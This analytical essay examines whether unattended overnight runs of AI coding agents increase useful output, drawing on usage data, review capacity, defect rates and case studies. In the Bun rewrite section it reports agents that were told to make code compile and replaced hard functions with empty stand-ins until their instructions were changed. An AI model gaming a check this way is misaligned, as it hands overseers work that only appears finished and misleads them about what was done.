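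Risk can also rise during a run. The agent's summaries of its earlier steps lose detail, and a small early flaw gets harder to remove as more code depends on it. An agent with this problem does worse towards dawn than in the evening, so starting fresh on a new task at midnight would help it more than the constant-risk calculations imply.

Splitting the night into separate tasks protects the team only if the tasks fail independently. If 16 bug fixes all rely on the same mistaken note about how the database works, the agent can get all 16 wrong. It may still average 14 good fixes a night, with all 16 correct on most nights and none on a few. If the agent wrote its own tests from the same note, they will not catch the errors.

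## Do agents in fact run at night and at weekends?

Sixteen bug fixes a night are worth something only if people start their agents in the evening, and few organisations publish when their agents run. The public evidence from 2026 consists of one total from OpenAI, daily counts of pull requests on GitHub, and logs of coding sessions that researchers collected for other purposes.

### Twenty-five agent-hours per workday

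OpenAI calculated that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, or about 24.8 agent-hours, for every workday of human labour. Many arrangements would give roughly this total, including one agent running around the clock for each researcher.

| What one person's agents do on a working day | Agent-hours | Agent-workdays | Agent-hours outside 9:00 to 17:00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
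| One agent runs for 24 hours | 24 | 3 | 16 |
| Three agents run from 9:00 to 17:00 | 24 | 3 | 0 |
| Eight agents run from 13:00 to 16:00 | 24 | 3 | 0 |
| Four agents run for 24 hours | 96 | 12 | 64 |

According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the total of eight agents in one afternoon includes subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts by itself. A researcher could reach that total by launching one agent that starts seven subagents.

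An agent that ran nonstop, including weekends, would log 4.2 agent-workdays per human workday. If OpenAI's total includes weekend running, 3.1 is about three quarters of what one such agent per person would log. The text of OpenAI's report does not split the hours by time of day or by weekday.

Use also varies widely between people. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of Codex running time on 11 June, while employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours a day. Reaching 71 hours takes at least three agents running around the clock, or nine during office hours, so the heaviest users must have run several at once whatever their schedule. These figures cover the whole company two months before the 3.1 figure, so they don't describe the same people. Spending in the research organisation was also uneven in August,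 when the median researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day and the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

The ratio of agent-hours to human hours among OpenAI's researchers was below one before June, so it more than tripled in about ten weeks. Running an agent for three shifts a day instead of one would triple the ratio, and so would running three agents at once instead of one. OpenAI's description fits extra agents better. OpenAI writes that researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions, and that a growing number run four or more at once. This doesn't rule out agents also running at night.

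### A second and a third shift?

Tunguz reads the figure as shift work, with one engineer supervising three eight-hour shifts of machine time while awake for only one. In a footnote, he assumes that half of the work done in the two extra shifts is usable, because more than half of OpenAI's longer tasks needed a person to step in. The extra shifts would then add one shift's worth of finished work, giving the company about twice the output for three times the running time.

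The calculation assumes that two thirds of agent-hours fall at night, which is the point in doubt. Tunguz also describes researchers who run four agents around the clock. That would be 96 agent-hours a day, nearly four times what OpenAI measured. OpenAI's concurrency figures are daily peaks that include subagents, so four agents may have overlapped for only a few minutes.

His yield of 50% rests on the intervention figure that he took for a failure rate. He further assumes that an hour of agent time produces as much as an hour of a person's time. Both assumptions can be written into one formula. If an agent works s times as fast as a person and a share y of its unattended work is usable, one day's output, in human shifts, is

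1 + 2 × s × y.

With s = 1 and y = 0.5, the result is a factor of 2, Tunguz's doubling. If y is 0.35, it falls to 1.7, and if agents are also four times as fast as people, it rises to 3.8. The doubling is therefore one value in a wide range, and an agent's speed matters as much as its error rate. OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as OpenAI's own usage figures have risen.

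Tunguz also says that a 40-fold rise in spending bought three times the work-hours. The 40-fold figure is growth over time, from $14 a day for the median researcher in late March to more than $600 in mid-August, while the threefold figure is the ratio of agent time to human time in August alone. That ratio was still below one before June, so agent-hours may have grown far more than threefold since March, and the extra spending may have bought much more running time than he suggests.

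A company that ran its agents in three shifts would also show a figure of 3.1, so his reading could be correct for some researchers. Evidence for it has to come from records that include a date or an hour.

### Weekends on public GitHub

Amplifying's *Agent Trends* counts public GitHub pull requests that carry a coding agent's mark. Between 11 May and 31 October 2026, it found 2.3% fewer on an average weekend day than on an average weekday. In an earlier snapshot, covering 11 May to 26 August, the weekend figure was 10.7% lower.

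| Agent | Pull requests per weekday | Per weekend day | Weekend change, to October | Weekend change, to August | Type of count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 93,703 | 94,576 | +0.9% | −10.5% | Estimate |
| Codex | 28,566 | 26,485 | −7.3% | −10.7% | Estimate |
| Cursor | 10,674 | 9,541 | −10.6% | −14.9% | Estimate |
| Jules (Google) | 5,043 | 4,936 | −2.1% | −1.3% | Exact |
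| Copilot | 2,687 | 2,096 | −22.0% | −22.7% | Exact |
| Devin | 1,357 | 1,190 | −12.3% | −17.1% | Exact |

People opened only 2.3% fewer of these pull requests per day at weekends than on weekdays, which doesn't fit well with Amplifying's conclusion that coding agents are mostly a workday tool. An even spread across the week would put 28.6% of them on Saturday and Sunday, and the actual share was 28.1%. Copilot's share was 23.8%, which is a clearer workday pattern but still includes substantial weekend activity.

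Claude Code accounts for two thirds of the total, so it largely determines the result. Without it, the weekend dip is 8.4%. Claude Code's daily weekend count went from 10.5% below its weekday level in August to slightly above it in October. If Amplifying left its earlier counts unrevised, Claude Code users opened about 143,000 pull requests per weekend day in September and October, compared with 131,000 per weekday. Either the users' habits or the estimates changed sharply at the end of the summer.

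The exact counts give reason for caution about the estimates. Copilot, Jules and Devin open pull requests through their own accounts or workflows, so Amplifying can count every one. Together, these dipped by 9.5% at weekends in both snapshots, but they make up only 6% of the total. Amplifying estimates the other 94% from marks that Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave on their work. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can turn such marks off in a configuration file. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) also reports that some users are extremely active, and a few such accounts running on a schedule could raise the weekend numbers even if most teams changed nothing.

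Even a perfect count would have trouble separating unattended agents from people working in their free time. Public GitHub is full of hobby and open-source projects, while companies keep most of their code in private repositories. A student who spends Saturday afternoon typing instructions to Claude Code adds to the weekend count just as a company's unattended agent does. Amplifying itself uses the size of the weekend dip to infer who the customers are, taking Copilot's 22% dip as a sign of business users and Claude Code's lack of one as a sign of individuals.

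We also can't tell from a daily count whether agents work on weeknights, because an agent that finishes at 3:00 on a Wednesday and one that finishes at 15:00 both add one to Wednesday. The count uses the date of the pull request, so code that an agent writes on Saturday counts toward Monday if its owner opens the pull request then. Time zones can also shift the date, since 17:00 on a Friday in California is 00:00 on Saturday in Universal Time in summer.

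Copilot's dip is probably due to how its sessions start. *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of records from Copilot's cloud agent, lists what triggered each session from May 2025 to late September 2026. Comments on a pull request account for 29.5%, assigned issues for 18.0%, prompts typed on the GitHub website for 15.9% and reviews for 12.8%. Together with smaller categories of the same kind, these direct requests make up about 87% of sessions. Another 10.8% come through the programming interface, chat or connected services such as Slack, and some of these may be triggered automatically. Failed automated tests or builds start 1.9%, and scheduled runs are among the rare triggers that together make up the last 0.1%. An agent that nearly always waits for a request will be quiet when the people who make requests are at home, although a session that starts at 16:55 can still run into the evening.

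### What sessions do when nobody is typing

Session logs show when an agent stops and starts, which pull requests do not. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 hours of records from a coding agent in commercial use, covering 35,037 sessions. In the median session, the model or its tools were working for 20% of the session's lifetime, and in 70% of sessions they were working for less than half of it. Some sessions paused overnight, but most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes.

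Those short pauses make up most of the count, but not necessarily most of the paused hours. One 16-hour overnight pause lasts as long as 192 five-minute pauses. A 24-hour sample also cuts off any pause that began before it or outlasted it, and it can't be used to compare a Wednesday with a Sunday.

*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from 3.2 million users in the United States during the first full week of June 2026. Activity peaked in the daytime at four to five times its baseline and dropped substantially at night and at the weekend. As a rough guide, if activity were 4.5 times the baseline from 9:00 to 17:00 and at the baseline for the other sixteen hours, about 31% of a weekday's activity would fall outside office hours, compared with 67% for agents that ran evenly around the clock.

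There were fewer sessions at weekends, but they averaged 27 to 33 calls to the model, against 22 to 28 on weekdays. Users who hand over long multi-step jobs were also relatively more active. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers take on more ambitious tasks when nobody interrupts them. That explanation assumes the developers were at their desks, and the traces don't show how many had left their agents to run unattended.

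Liu and colleagues put the median idle time between a user's turns at about 25 minutes, with some gaps of more than a day where people picked up a session the next morning. Other numbers in the study suggest that a typical pause is much shorter. Half of all sessions ended within 4.2 minutes, and the agent's tools were idle for a median of 4.1 minutes from one turn to the next. The 25-minute figure comes from a chart that plots sessions, while the 4.1-minute figure covers single gaps, which may explain part of the difference. In sessions with more than one turn, waiting for the user took up a median of 80% of the time, which agrees well with what Chang and colleagues found.

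*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest data on the long pauses, though from a much smaller sample of about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions, collected from 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. Waiting for the person took 92.3% of all session time. Counting only the first hour of each pause lowers that share to 64.3% and the average wait per session from 7.6 hours to 1.2, so about 84% of the waiting came after a pause had already lasted an hour. Half of the pauses were shorter than 1.4 minutes, but one in a hundred lasted 13.9 hours or more, roughly the time between 19:00 and 9:00.

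#### Waiting for instructions or for approval

None of these shares measures how much work is lost to approval gates. Zhu and colleagues count the time until the user's next message, and the agent has usually finished its task before then. If a session is left open overnight after the agent has answered a question, the agent is idle because it has no further instructions, and removing the gates would not put it to work.

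For about 253,000 Codex commands, Zhu and colleagues also compared the time from the agent's request to the result with the time the command took to run. The difference includes any wait for permission, along with technical delays. It totaled 77.8 hours over the whole period and was no more than about ten seconds for 99% of commands. A single approval that waited from 17:00 to 9:00 would have made up about a fifth of that total.

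In this group, agents very rarely stopped overnight to wait for approval of a step, and the idle nights came almost entirely from agents with nothing left to do. The group is small, with 22 Codex users, and the developers were recording their own use for a study of AI systems, so they may have chosen looser approval settings than a bank would. The timings also cover only 87% of Codex commands and would miss an agent that asked a question in an ordinary message and ended its turn. A team with strict settings could lose far more of its nights to waiting for approval.

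If many teams resemble this one, they could use most of the unused night hours without changing an approval gate. A developer who wants overnight work first needs to leave the agent a job long enough to fill the evening, or a list of short ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, half an office week, so many of them have unused hours in the daytime too.

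### The missing record

A table of agent-hours for each hour of the week, in the user's local time, would settle most of the disagreement over the 3.1 figure. If each researcher had one agent running nonstop, 76% of agent-hours would fall outside office hours, but if researchers ran three agents during the day, almost none would. OpenAI must already have its agents' start and end times, because it adds up their running time.

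A record of running hours alone would still not separate attended from unattended running. The programmer 0x4d44 reached 80 hours a week by checking on agents in the evenings, and a table of running hours would count those evenings as night work. The record therefore also needs the time of the last human input and a label for whether the agent was working, waiting for approval or finished. To measure throughput, it would also have to show whether the team accepted each run's result.

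Zhu and colleagues have already released the times of user messages and agent steps, with names replaced by stable codes. Anyone could find each developer's gaps of, say, six hours without a message and add up how long agents worked during them. That would give a first direct measurement of unattended hours, for 43 people. Liu and colleagues plan to publish a cleaned version of their Copilot data, which would allow the same count for far more users. But those data cover only agents that run inside a code editor, which often stop when the owner shuts the laptop.

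## What happens when the reviewers come back?

Work that agents produce overnight waits at a release gate until someone checks it, and checking starts at 9:00. The amount of work a team accepts per day is therefore the smaller of what its agents produce and what its people can check.

Suppose reviewers can check ten changes a day, and daytime agents finish eight, all of them good. The team then adds a night shift that finishes twelve more. Reviewers now accept ten changes a day, only two more than before, and the other ten join a backlog. The table shows how the backlog grows over four weeks.

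| Changes agents finish per working day | Changes accepted per day | Backlog after four weeks | Wait for a change that joins the queue then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | Under a day |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | Under a day |
| 12 | 10 | 40 | 4 working days |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 20 working days |

In the last row, running agents overnight has made the team slower in calendar time. An agent may finish a change sixteen hours sooner, but the change then waits four weeks for a reviewer. By then reviewers have merged 200 other changes, and the program may no longer match the version the agent worked on. Reviewers could check the newest changes first, but then they would never get to the older ones, and the money spent on those would be wasted.

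Rejected work also takes up review time. Suppose reviewers accept 90% of daytime changes, because engineers correct the agents as they go, but only half of the overnight ones. Without a night shift, the team accepts 7.2 changes a day. With one, if reviewers pick changes at random from the queue, they check an average of four daytime changes and six overnight ones and accept only 6.6. If they check the daytime changes first, they accept 8.2, so the extra hours help or hurt depending on which changes reviewers check first.

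Overnight changes may also take longer to check. According to the blog tianpan.co, a reviewer usually knows why a colleague took on a job and how they planned to do it, but has to reconstruct an unattended agent's decisions from what it left behind.

### Has review become the limit?

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, and uses colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months to account for company-wide trends.

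Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target after ten months. Some of that rise came from changes that affected everyone. A more cautious estimate, by He and colleagues, is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company changed how it reviewed code.

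| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume gives a rough measure of review capacity. The number of pull requests that a person commented on rose about 1.7 times, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Each reviewer therefore examined about as much code in detail as before, and most of the added work got a silent approval or an automated review.

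Detailed review stayed slow. Before the rise, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented human review took at least 63 hours from the first code to the merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall waiting times fell, but He and colleagues attribute this to work bypassing human reviewers, who were no faster than before.

This is a single company, and an unusually favourable case because it put no limit on what engineers could spend on AI tools. It also shows that, even without much night work, a team can produce more than its reviewers can handle. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain in output. Activity more than five hours from a developer's usual time of day rose only from 7% to 11% of the total, even though that count includes code saved by agents. A night shift would have added work to a review queue that was already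 too long.

#### Where the 98% and 91% come from

According to a widely repeated claim, teams that use AI heavily merge 98% more pull requests but take 91% longer to review them. The tianpan.co post attributes the claim to an unnamed study of more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams. The study is a 2025 report by Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* include the report's main findings and method.

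Faros collected records from the tools that teams use to write, review and release code. For each team, it compared the two quarters when the fewest developers used AI with the two quarters when the most did, so anything else that changed between those quarters could affect the result. The average pull request also grew by 154%, so reviews may have taken longer both because there was more to read and because reviewers were busier.

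The figures are also a poor guide to overnight agents. Faros did the analysis in June 2025, when most of the developers in its data used only autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types.

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers and more recent tools. Merged pull requests per developer rose by only 16% between low and high AI use. According to Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?*, the median wait for a first review rose by 157% and the median time in review by 442%. Faros thinks slow review is the most likely reason the increase in merges fell from 98% to 16%. That could be right, but the two reports cover different sets of companies, and Faros warns against reading precise trends into the difference. Even in the 2026 data, agents working on their own opened fewer than 1% of pull requests.

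#### Faster merging in open source

Public projects seem to show the opposite. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), developers merged every agent's pull requests faster, on average, than those written by people. Pull requests from four of the five agents examined also drew more comments.

Much of this speed may come from skipping review. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests that people made with AI in open-source projects had no review or comment from anyone but the person who opened them. The share was 87% among contributors who owned none of the code and 61% among its main owners, so the people who probably knew the code least got the least scrutiny. Contributors may have checked the agent's work before submitting it, but quick merging in these projects still doesn't show that reviewers have time to spare.

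He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as written by AI waited about 15% longer for a first human review, then took about 20% longer to merge. The 15% is far below the claim on tianpan.co that agents' pull requests wait several times longer for a reviewer.

### From merged code to released software

Merged code still has to become something people can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using public activity and Microsoft's records of which AI tools they used. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

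The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Output per developer | Compared with no adoption |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

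Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one can replace the other. At zero, neither can replace the other, so extra output from agents adds nothing once people are fully occupied, as in the example of the ten reviewers. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to zero.

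With an elasticity of 0.25 and, for illustration, equal weights on the two inputs, a stage's output is

(½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the agents' output, H is human effort and both start at 1. Doubling A while H stays the same raises the stage's output by 21%. Raising A without limit raises it by only 26%. A night shift that doubles what agents write would therefore get most of the possible gain at that stage, and a weekend shift on top would add very little.

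Counting releases probably understates the gain, since a team that releases once a month can put twice as many improvements into each release. However, Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no rise in the new apps' total use in the first three months after launch. The data on developers come mostly from public projects and miss much of the software that companies write for themselves.

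### How much of a night's work needs a person

*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests that Copilot's cloud agent opened between August and November 2025. Developers had assigned each job to the agent in a public project with at least 100 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks.

Nobody sent the agent back to do more work on 58% of the 7,581 pull requests. But developers closed 38% of these without merging them, and added their own code to 38% of the ones they merged. Only about 22% of all the pull requests were merged with no further work from the agent and no code from developers.

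In the other 42%, a developer asked the agent for revisions at least once, with a median of two rounds. Developers merged 78% of these, compared with 62% of those where nobody asked for revisions. Feedback may have improved the work, or developers may have given feedback only when the work was promising. One developer gave up after nine rounds, assigned the same job to Copilot again, and merged the second attempt after six more rounds.

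The agent's first run lasted a median of 15 minutes, and later runs were usually shorter. In one example, a pull request took 6 hours and 17 minutes from opening to merging, and the agent worked for only 36 minutes of that time. If the agent had opened it at 17:00, the first round of feedback would have waited until morning.

At the rates Sohail and colleagues found, a team that filled a 16-hour night with 15-minute jobs, run one after another, would have about 64 pull requests at 9:00. About 14 would be ready to merge as they stood, and about 27 would need at least one more round with the agent. Developers would finish another nine themselves and discard 14. They would have to look at all 64 to find out which were which, and at ten a day that would take more than six working days. The agents in this study date from 2025, and newer ones probably need less help, as OpenAI's rising share of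 unaided tasks suggests. Even if all 64 were good, checking them would take just as long unless reviewers worked faster.

#### What checking costs

*Balancing AI tensions*, from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, reports that developers often spend the time they save writing code on auditing it, and calls this a "verification tax". *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey about AI answered by 412 employees of JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. Among 67 usable answers about what took up time when working with coding agents, 49% mentioned wrong or poor output and 18% mentioned checking.

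Some of the extra work falls on people who did not run the agent. Of 299 people who answered a question about it, 55% had dealt with material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads, whose approval a gate often requires, were more likely to report this than others (73% compared with 50%).

These 1.6 hours are far less than the median of ten hours a week that engineers said their own coding agents saved them. Both figures are people's own estimates, and respondents could only guess which of their colleagues' material came from an AI.

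Agarwal and colleagues also compared how many tokens 404 JetBrains engineers used each week with how many commits they made. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made about 10% more commits. If the same relation held for an agent that ran nonstop and used 4.2 times as many tokens as in office hours, commits would rise by about 20%, though the increase could be anywhere from 4% to 58%. This is a rough guide, because engineers chose how much to use their agents and often used them for research or planning that leads to no commit.

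### The case for a 24-hour cycle

McKinsey is much more optimistic about giving agents work each evening, in a cycle it calls the 24-hour sprint. At 9:00 the next morning, the product owner, who decides what the team builds, finds a tested feature with a summary of trade-offs and open decisions. The team reviews the results that morning, reorders its list of jobs and prepares the next night's work.

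This cycle can work under the capacity rule as long as the team can check a night's output before the next night begins. Tests and a clear summary make that easier. But if McKinsey's reported three- to fivefold gains are in output per person, each person has three to five times as much to check. At the company He and colleagues studied, the load per reviewer only doubled, and the share of pull requests that received a human review with comments still fell by almost half.

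McKinsey's evidence is thin. It doesn't name the companies that saw these gains, say how many there were or explain how productivity was measured. McKinsey advises companies on such reorganisations, so it benefits if readers believe the gains are large. It also recommends starting with the biggest programmes, such as modernising old systems, but He et al. found the smallest gains in old code. AI use raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, and the latter was not statistically significant.

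A small team building something new, with good automated tests and few approvals from other departments, might achieve gains of this size. But even the low end of McKinsey's range is well above the doubling that He and colleagues measured after ten months at a company with nearly ideal conditions.

### Merging without human review

Automated tests raise the limit if the team trusts them enough to merge some changes without a person. If people can check R changes a day and tests clear a share p of all changes on their own, the team can accept up to

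R ÷ (1 − p)

changes a day. With ten reviews a day and half of the changes cleared by tests, the limit is 20, enough for the whole output of the day and night shifts. If the tests clear four fifths of changes, the limit is 50.

Merging changes without review lets more faults through. Suppose one change in ten has a fault that the tests miss, and a reviewer would catch half of those. When reviewers check ten changes a day, a fault gets through every second day. If the team merges ten more changes a day without review, another fault gets through every day. The team then accepts twice as much work, with three times as many faults. If the reviewers also fix the faults, and each fix takes as long as reviewing five changes, the extra repairs cancel up to half of the gain.

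Merging a change without review makes sense if the time saved is worth more than the average cost of the faults a reviewer would have caught. In this example, a reviewer would catch a fault in one change out of 20. If a fault costs $1,000 to fix, skipping review costs an average of $50 per change, which is probably less than the cost of the reviewer's time. If a fault in the payment system costs $100,000, the average is $5,000 per change.

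#### What happened to defects

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality as human review declined. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They had no records of failures in running software, and their data may cover too short a period to show slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

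Faros reports much worse results. Between low and high AI use, bugs per developer rose by 54%, and production incidents (failures in software already in use) per pull request more than tripled. Teams also merged 31% more pull requests without any review.

Skipped reviews can explain only a small part of the rise in incidents. Even if every incident came from an unreviewed change, 31% more of those changes would add only about 31% more incidents, unless the changes had also become more faulty. The rest of the rise may have come from larger or worse changes, from reviewers approving more changes without reading closely, or from companies recording incidents more carefully. A company that requires human approval for every change might still see more incidents if its reviewers have too much to read.

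Unreviewed merging is riskier at night, because nobody is watching for failures. If an agent merges a faulty change at 14:00, an engineer may notice within minutes and undo it, but the same change merged at 2:00 may affect customers until 9:00 unless monitoring software detects the failure and restores the earlier version. By then the agent may also have built several more changes on top of the faulty one, which the reviewers would have to untangle before starting on the rest of the queue.

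## Which kinds of work gain from the extra hours?

An unattended night of agent work can be worth a lot to one team and almost nothing to another. One reason is that monitoring software can undo a faulty merge overnight, but many kinds of work have no similar safeguard. Five conditions account for most of the difference.

1. A machine can check the result. Nobody reads the agent's work before 9:00, so tests, a compiler or a measured score must expose its mistakes.
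2. The agent needs no answer from a person or office that is closed. That includes more people than the reviewer. A job may need a password from a colleague, a quotation from a supplier or a client's opinion of a draft, and one such question at 19:00 can cost the rest of the night.
3. The team can undo mistakes. An engineer can restore an old version of a file in seconds, but nobody can unsend an email or recover deleted records that have no copy.
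4. The steps depend on one another. Several daytime agents can replace a night spent on separate jobs, but they cannot speed up a chain in which each step needs the one before.
5. Someone can use the result sooner. Help desks and security teams meet this condition whenever a customer or an intruder turns up at night, but a report that nobody will read until Thursday gains nothing by being ready on Tuesday.

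An agent can do sound work overnight if a machine can check the work, the job needs no outside answers, and the team can undo the result. Whether that is worth more than doing the work by day depends on how closely the steps follow each other and on who is waiting. Companies and engineers reported nearly all the figures below about their own work, and several of them sell the tools they used.

### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

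Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, and memory faults kept crashing it. In May 2026 he had agents translate its 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such faults. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the work took 11 days, used about 64 agents at its peak and cost $165,000 in computing at list prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used.

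Bun already had a good check. Its tests are in a third language, so they ran unchanged on the new code, with about 60,000 tests and 1.4 million individual comparisons on one platform. The check still had loopholes. When Sumner told the agents to make the code compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. He noticed and changed the instructions, and the agents stopped a few hours later. The tests would have exposed the empty functions eventually, but only after the agents had wasted more hours.

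Sumner also settled the main questions in advance. He spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Even so, agents began interfering with each other's unsaved changes two minutes into the first full run, and he had to rewrite their instructions. He monitored the agents on most of the 11 days, so the nights were only partly unattended. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes one unattended stretch, when the agents fixed compiler errors from midnight to 11:30 while the team slept.

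In Sumner's published hourly log, 34% of the 6,502 commits fell in weekday office hours, 27% between midnight and 9:00, and 39% in the evenings or during the day at weekends. Commits are a crude measure of progress, since 59% of them came on a single Wednesday. That morning the agents made 944 commits between midnight and 5:00, then only 21 in the next four hours. Sumner blames the uneven pace on a disk setting he had forgotten to raise, which a person on duty might have corrected in minutes.

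The agents had to translate the code, then compile it, then pass the tests on one machine, and only then try all six platforms. About 234 hours passed between the first commit and the last. If the agents had worked only in office hours, at the same pace, the job would have taken nearly six weeks. Adding more agents would have been difficult, because the machine had already run out of disk space several times.

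The nights therefore saved at most about a month. Most users did not get the new version that quickly. Claude Code switched to it on 17 June, five weeks after the merge. Willison (2026), a programmer who examined his own copy of Claude Code, noted on 19 July that Bun's latest numbered release was still the one from 12 May, although a preview of the Rust version was available. The tests had missed 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. Real users could not try the new version before the merge, so merging earlier still helped, but the larger gain was the rewrite itself, which Sumner says his team would never have done by hand.

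### Small experiments, all night

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, released a program called autoresearch. As Karpathy (2026) describes it, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit only if the model improved. The agent keeps trying new edits overnight, and the owner wakes up to a log of the experiments.

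Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster (Kahn, 2026, *The Karpathy Loop*). Two days of continuous running equal six eight-hour working days. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19% gain from 37 experiments in one night. Red Hat (2026), a software company, ran Karpathy's program on its own product without human intervention and kept 29 of 198 changes, which improved the model's score by 2.3%. None of these figures comes from an outside test.

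*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the success of such loops to their score, a single number that either improves or doesn't, and to the five-minute limit, which caps the time one bad idea can waste. But if an agent tries hundreds of changes and keeps whatever raises the score, some will have raised it by luck. Researchers guard against this with held-out data, which the agent doesn't use to choose between changes. In *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026), a similar loop improved the held-out result for 28 of 100 training programs, and the extra hours brought no measured gain for the other 72.

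The loop is sequential on one machine, but using many machines can remove much of the waiting. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on rented computers, gave an agent 16 graphics processors. The agent took about eight hours to reach a result that would have taken one processor 72 hours, according to SkyPilot's simulation. A team that can rent 16 processors could start at 9:00 and finish by about 17:00. It would use 128 processor-hours instead of 72, which would cost roughly $110 more at about $2 an hour.

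The first 200 of SkyPilot's 910 experiments produced three quarters of the improvement. A single processor running ten experiments an hour would need 20 hours to run them, so for a researcher with one machine, the first night is very useful and the second and third are much less so.

### Proofs that a machine can check

A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from its rules, which is about as reliable a check as an unattended agent can have. The agent can attempt a lemma (an intermediate result) a hundred times overnight and keep the one attempt that passes, and the failures use only computing time. More attempts won't help if the lemma is too hard for the model, as METR found with repeated attempts at other tasks.

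Lean's check has two gaps. Lean lets an author mark a missing step with the word "sorry" and carry on, so the team must make sure that none of these marks remain. Lean also doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. A person should read the statement before going home, or the agent may spend the night proving the wrong one.

Running agents overnight helps less with proofs than the reliability of proof checking might suggest. Once someone has stated a lemma, other agents can build on it before anyone has proved it, so twenty agents can work on twenty lemmas in one afternoon. Few people need a proof by the next morning, though a chip maker waiting for proof that a circuit is correct before it starts manufacturing would be an exception.

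### Maintenance and overnight coding

Test repairs and small bug fixes suit a scheduled agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* outlines a nightly routine in which one agent selects the bug reports worth attempting and starts a helper for each, which works in its own copy of the code for at most 20 steps. Fixes that pass the tests go to a separate reviewing agent. Since the fixes are independent, several agents working in parallel could also finish them in a morning.

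Continuous testing makes better use of the hours. Since the Rust merge, Sumner's team has run a fuzzer around the clock. The fuzzer feeds Bun varied inputs to make it fail, Claude writes a fix for each fault, and people review the fixes. By 8 July, after at most eight weeks, 100 billion trials had led to about 15 pull requests, or roughly two a week. The fuzzer ran every night without leaving reviewers a backlog in the morning.

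Canva, the Australian design company, uses AI agents for ordinary programming overnight. *Canva CTO reveals AI agents write code overnight while engineers sleep* (Poughia, 2026) reports that engineers write detailed instructions by day for the agents to carry out at night. Brendan Humphreys, the chief technology officer, calls his senior engineers' jobs "largely review". He told an interviewer that the results are often "really impressive" (TechBriefly, 2026). Neither article gives a figure for how much code Canva accepts or how much sooner the code ships.

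The benefit of the extra hours depends on how long the job takes. An engineer who starts a 40-minute agent job at 16:00 can review the code the same afternoon, so leaving it until night would delay the review. Running overnight helps with jobs too long to finish in the rest of the working day, if someone has time to check them the next morning.

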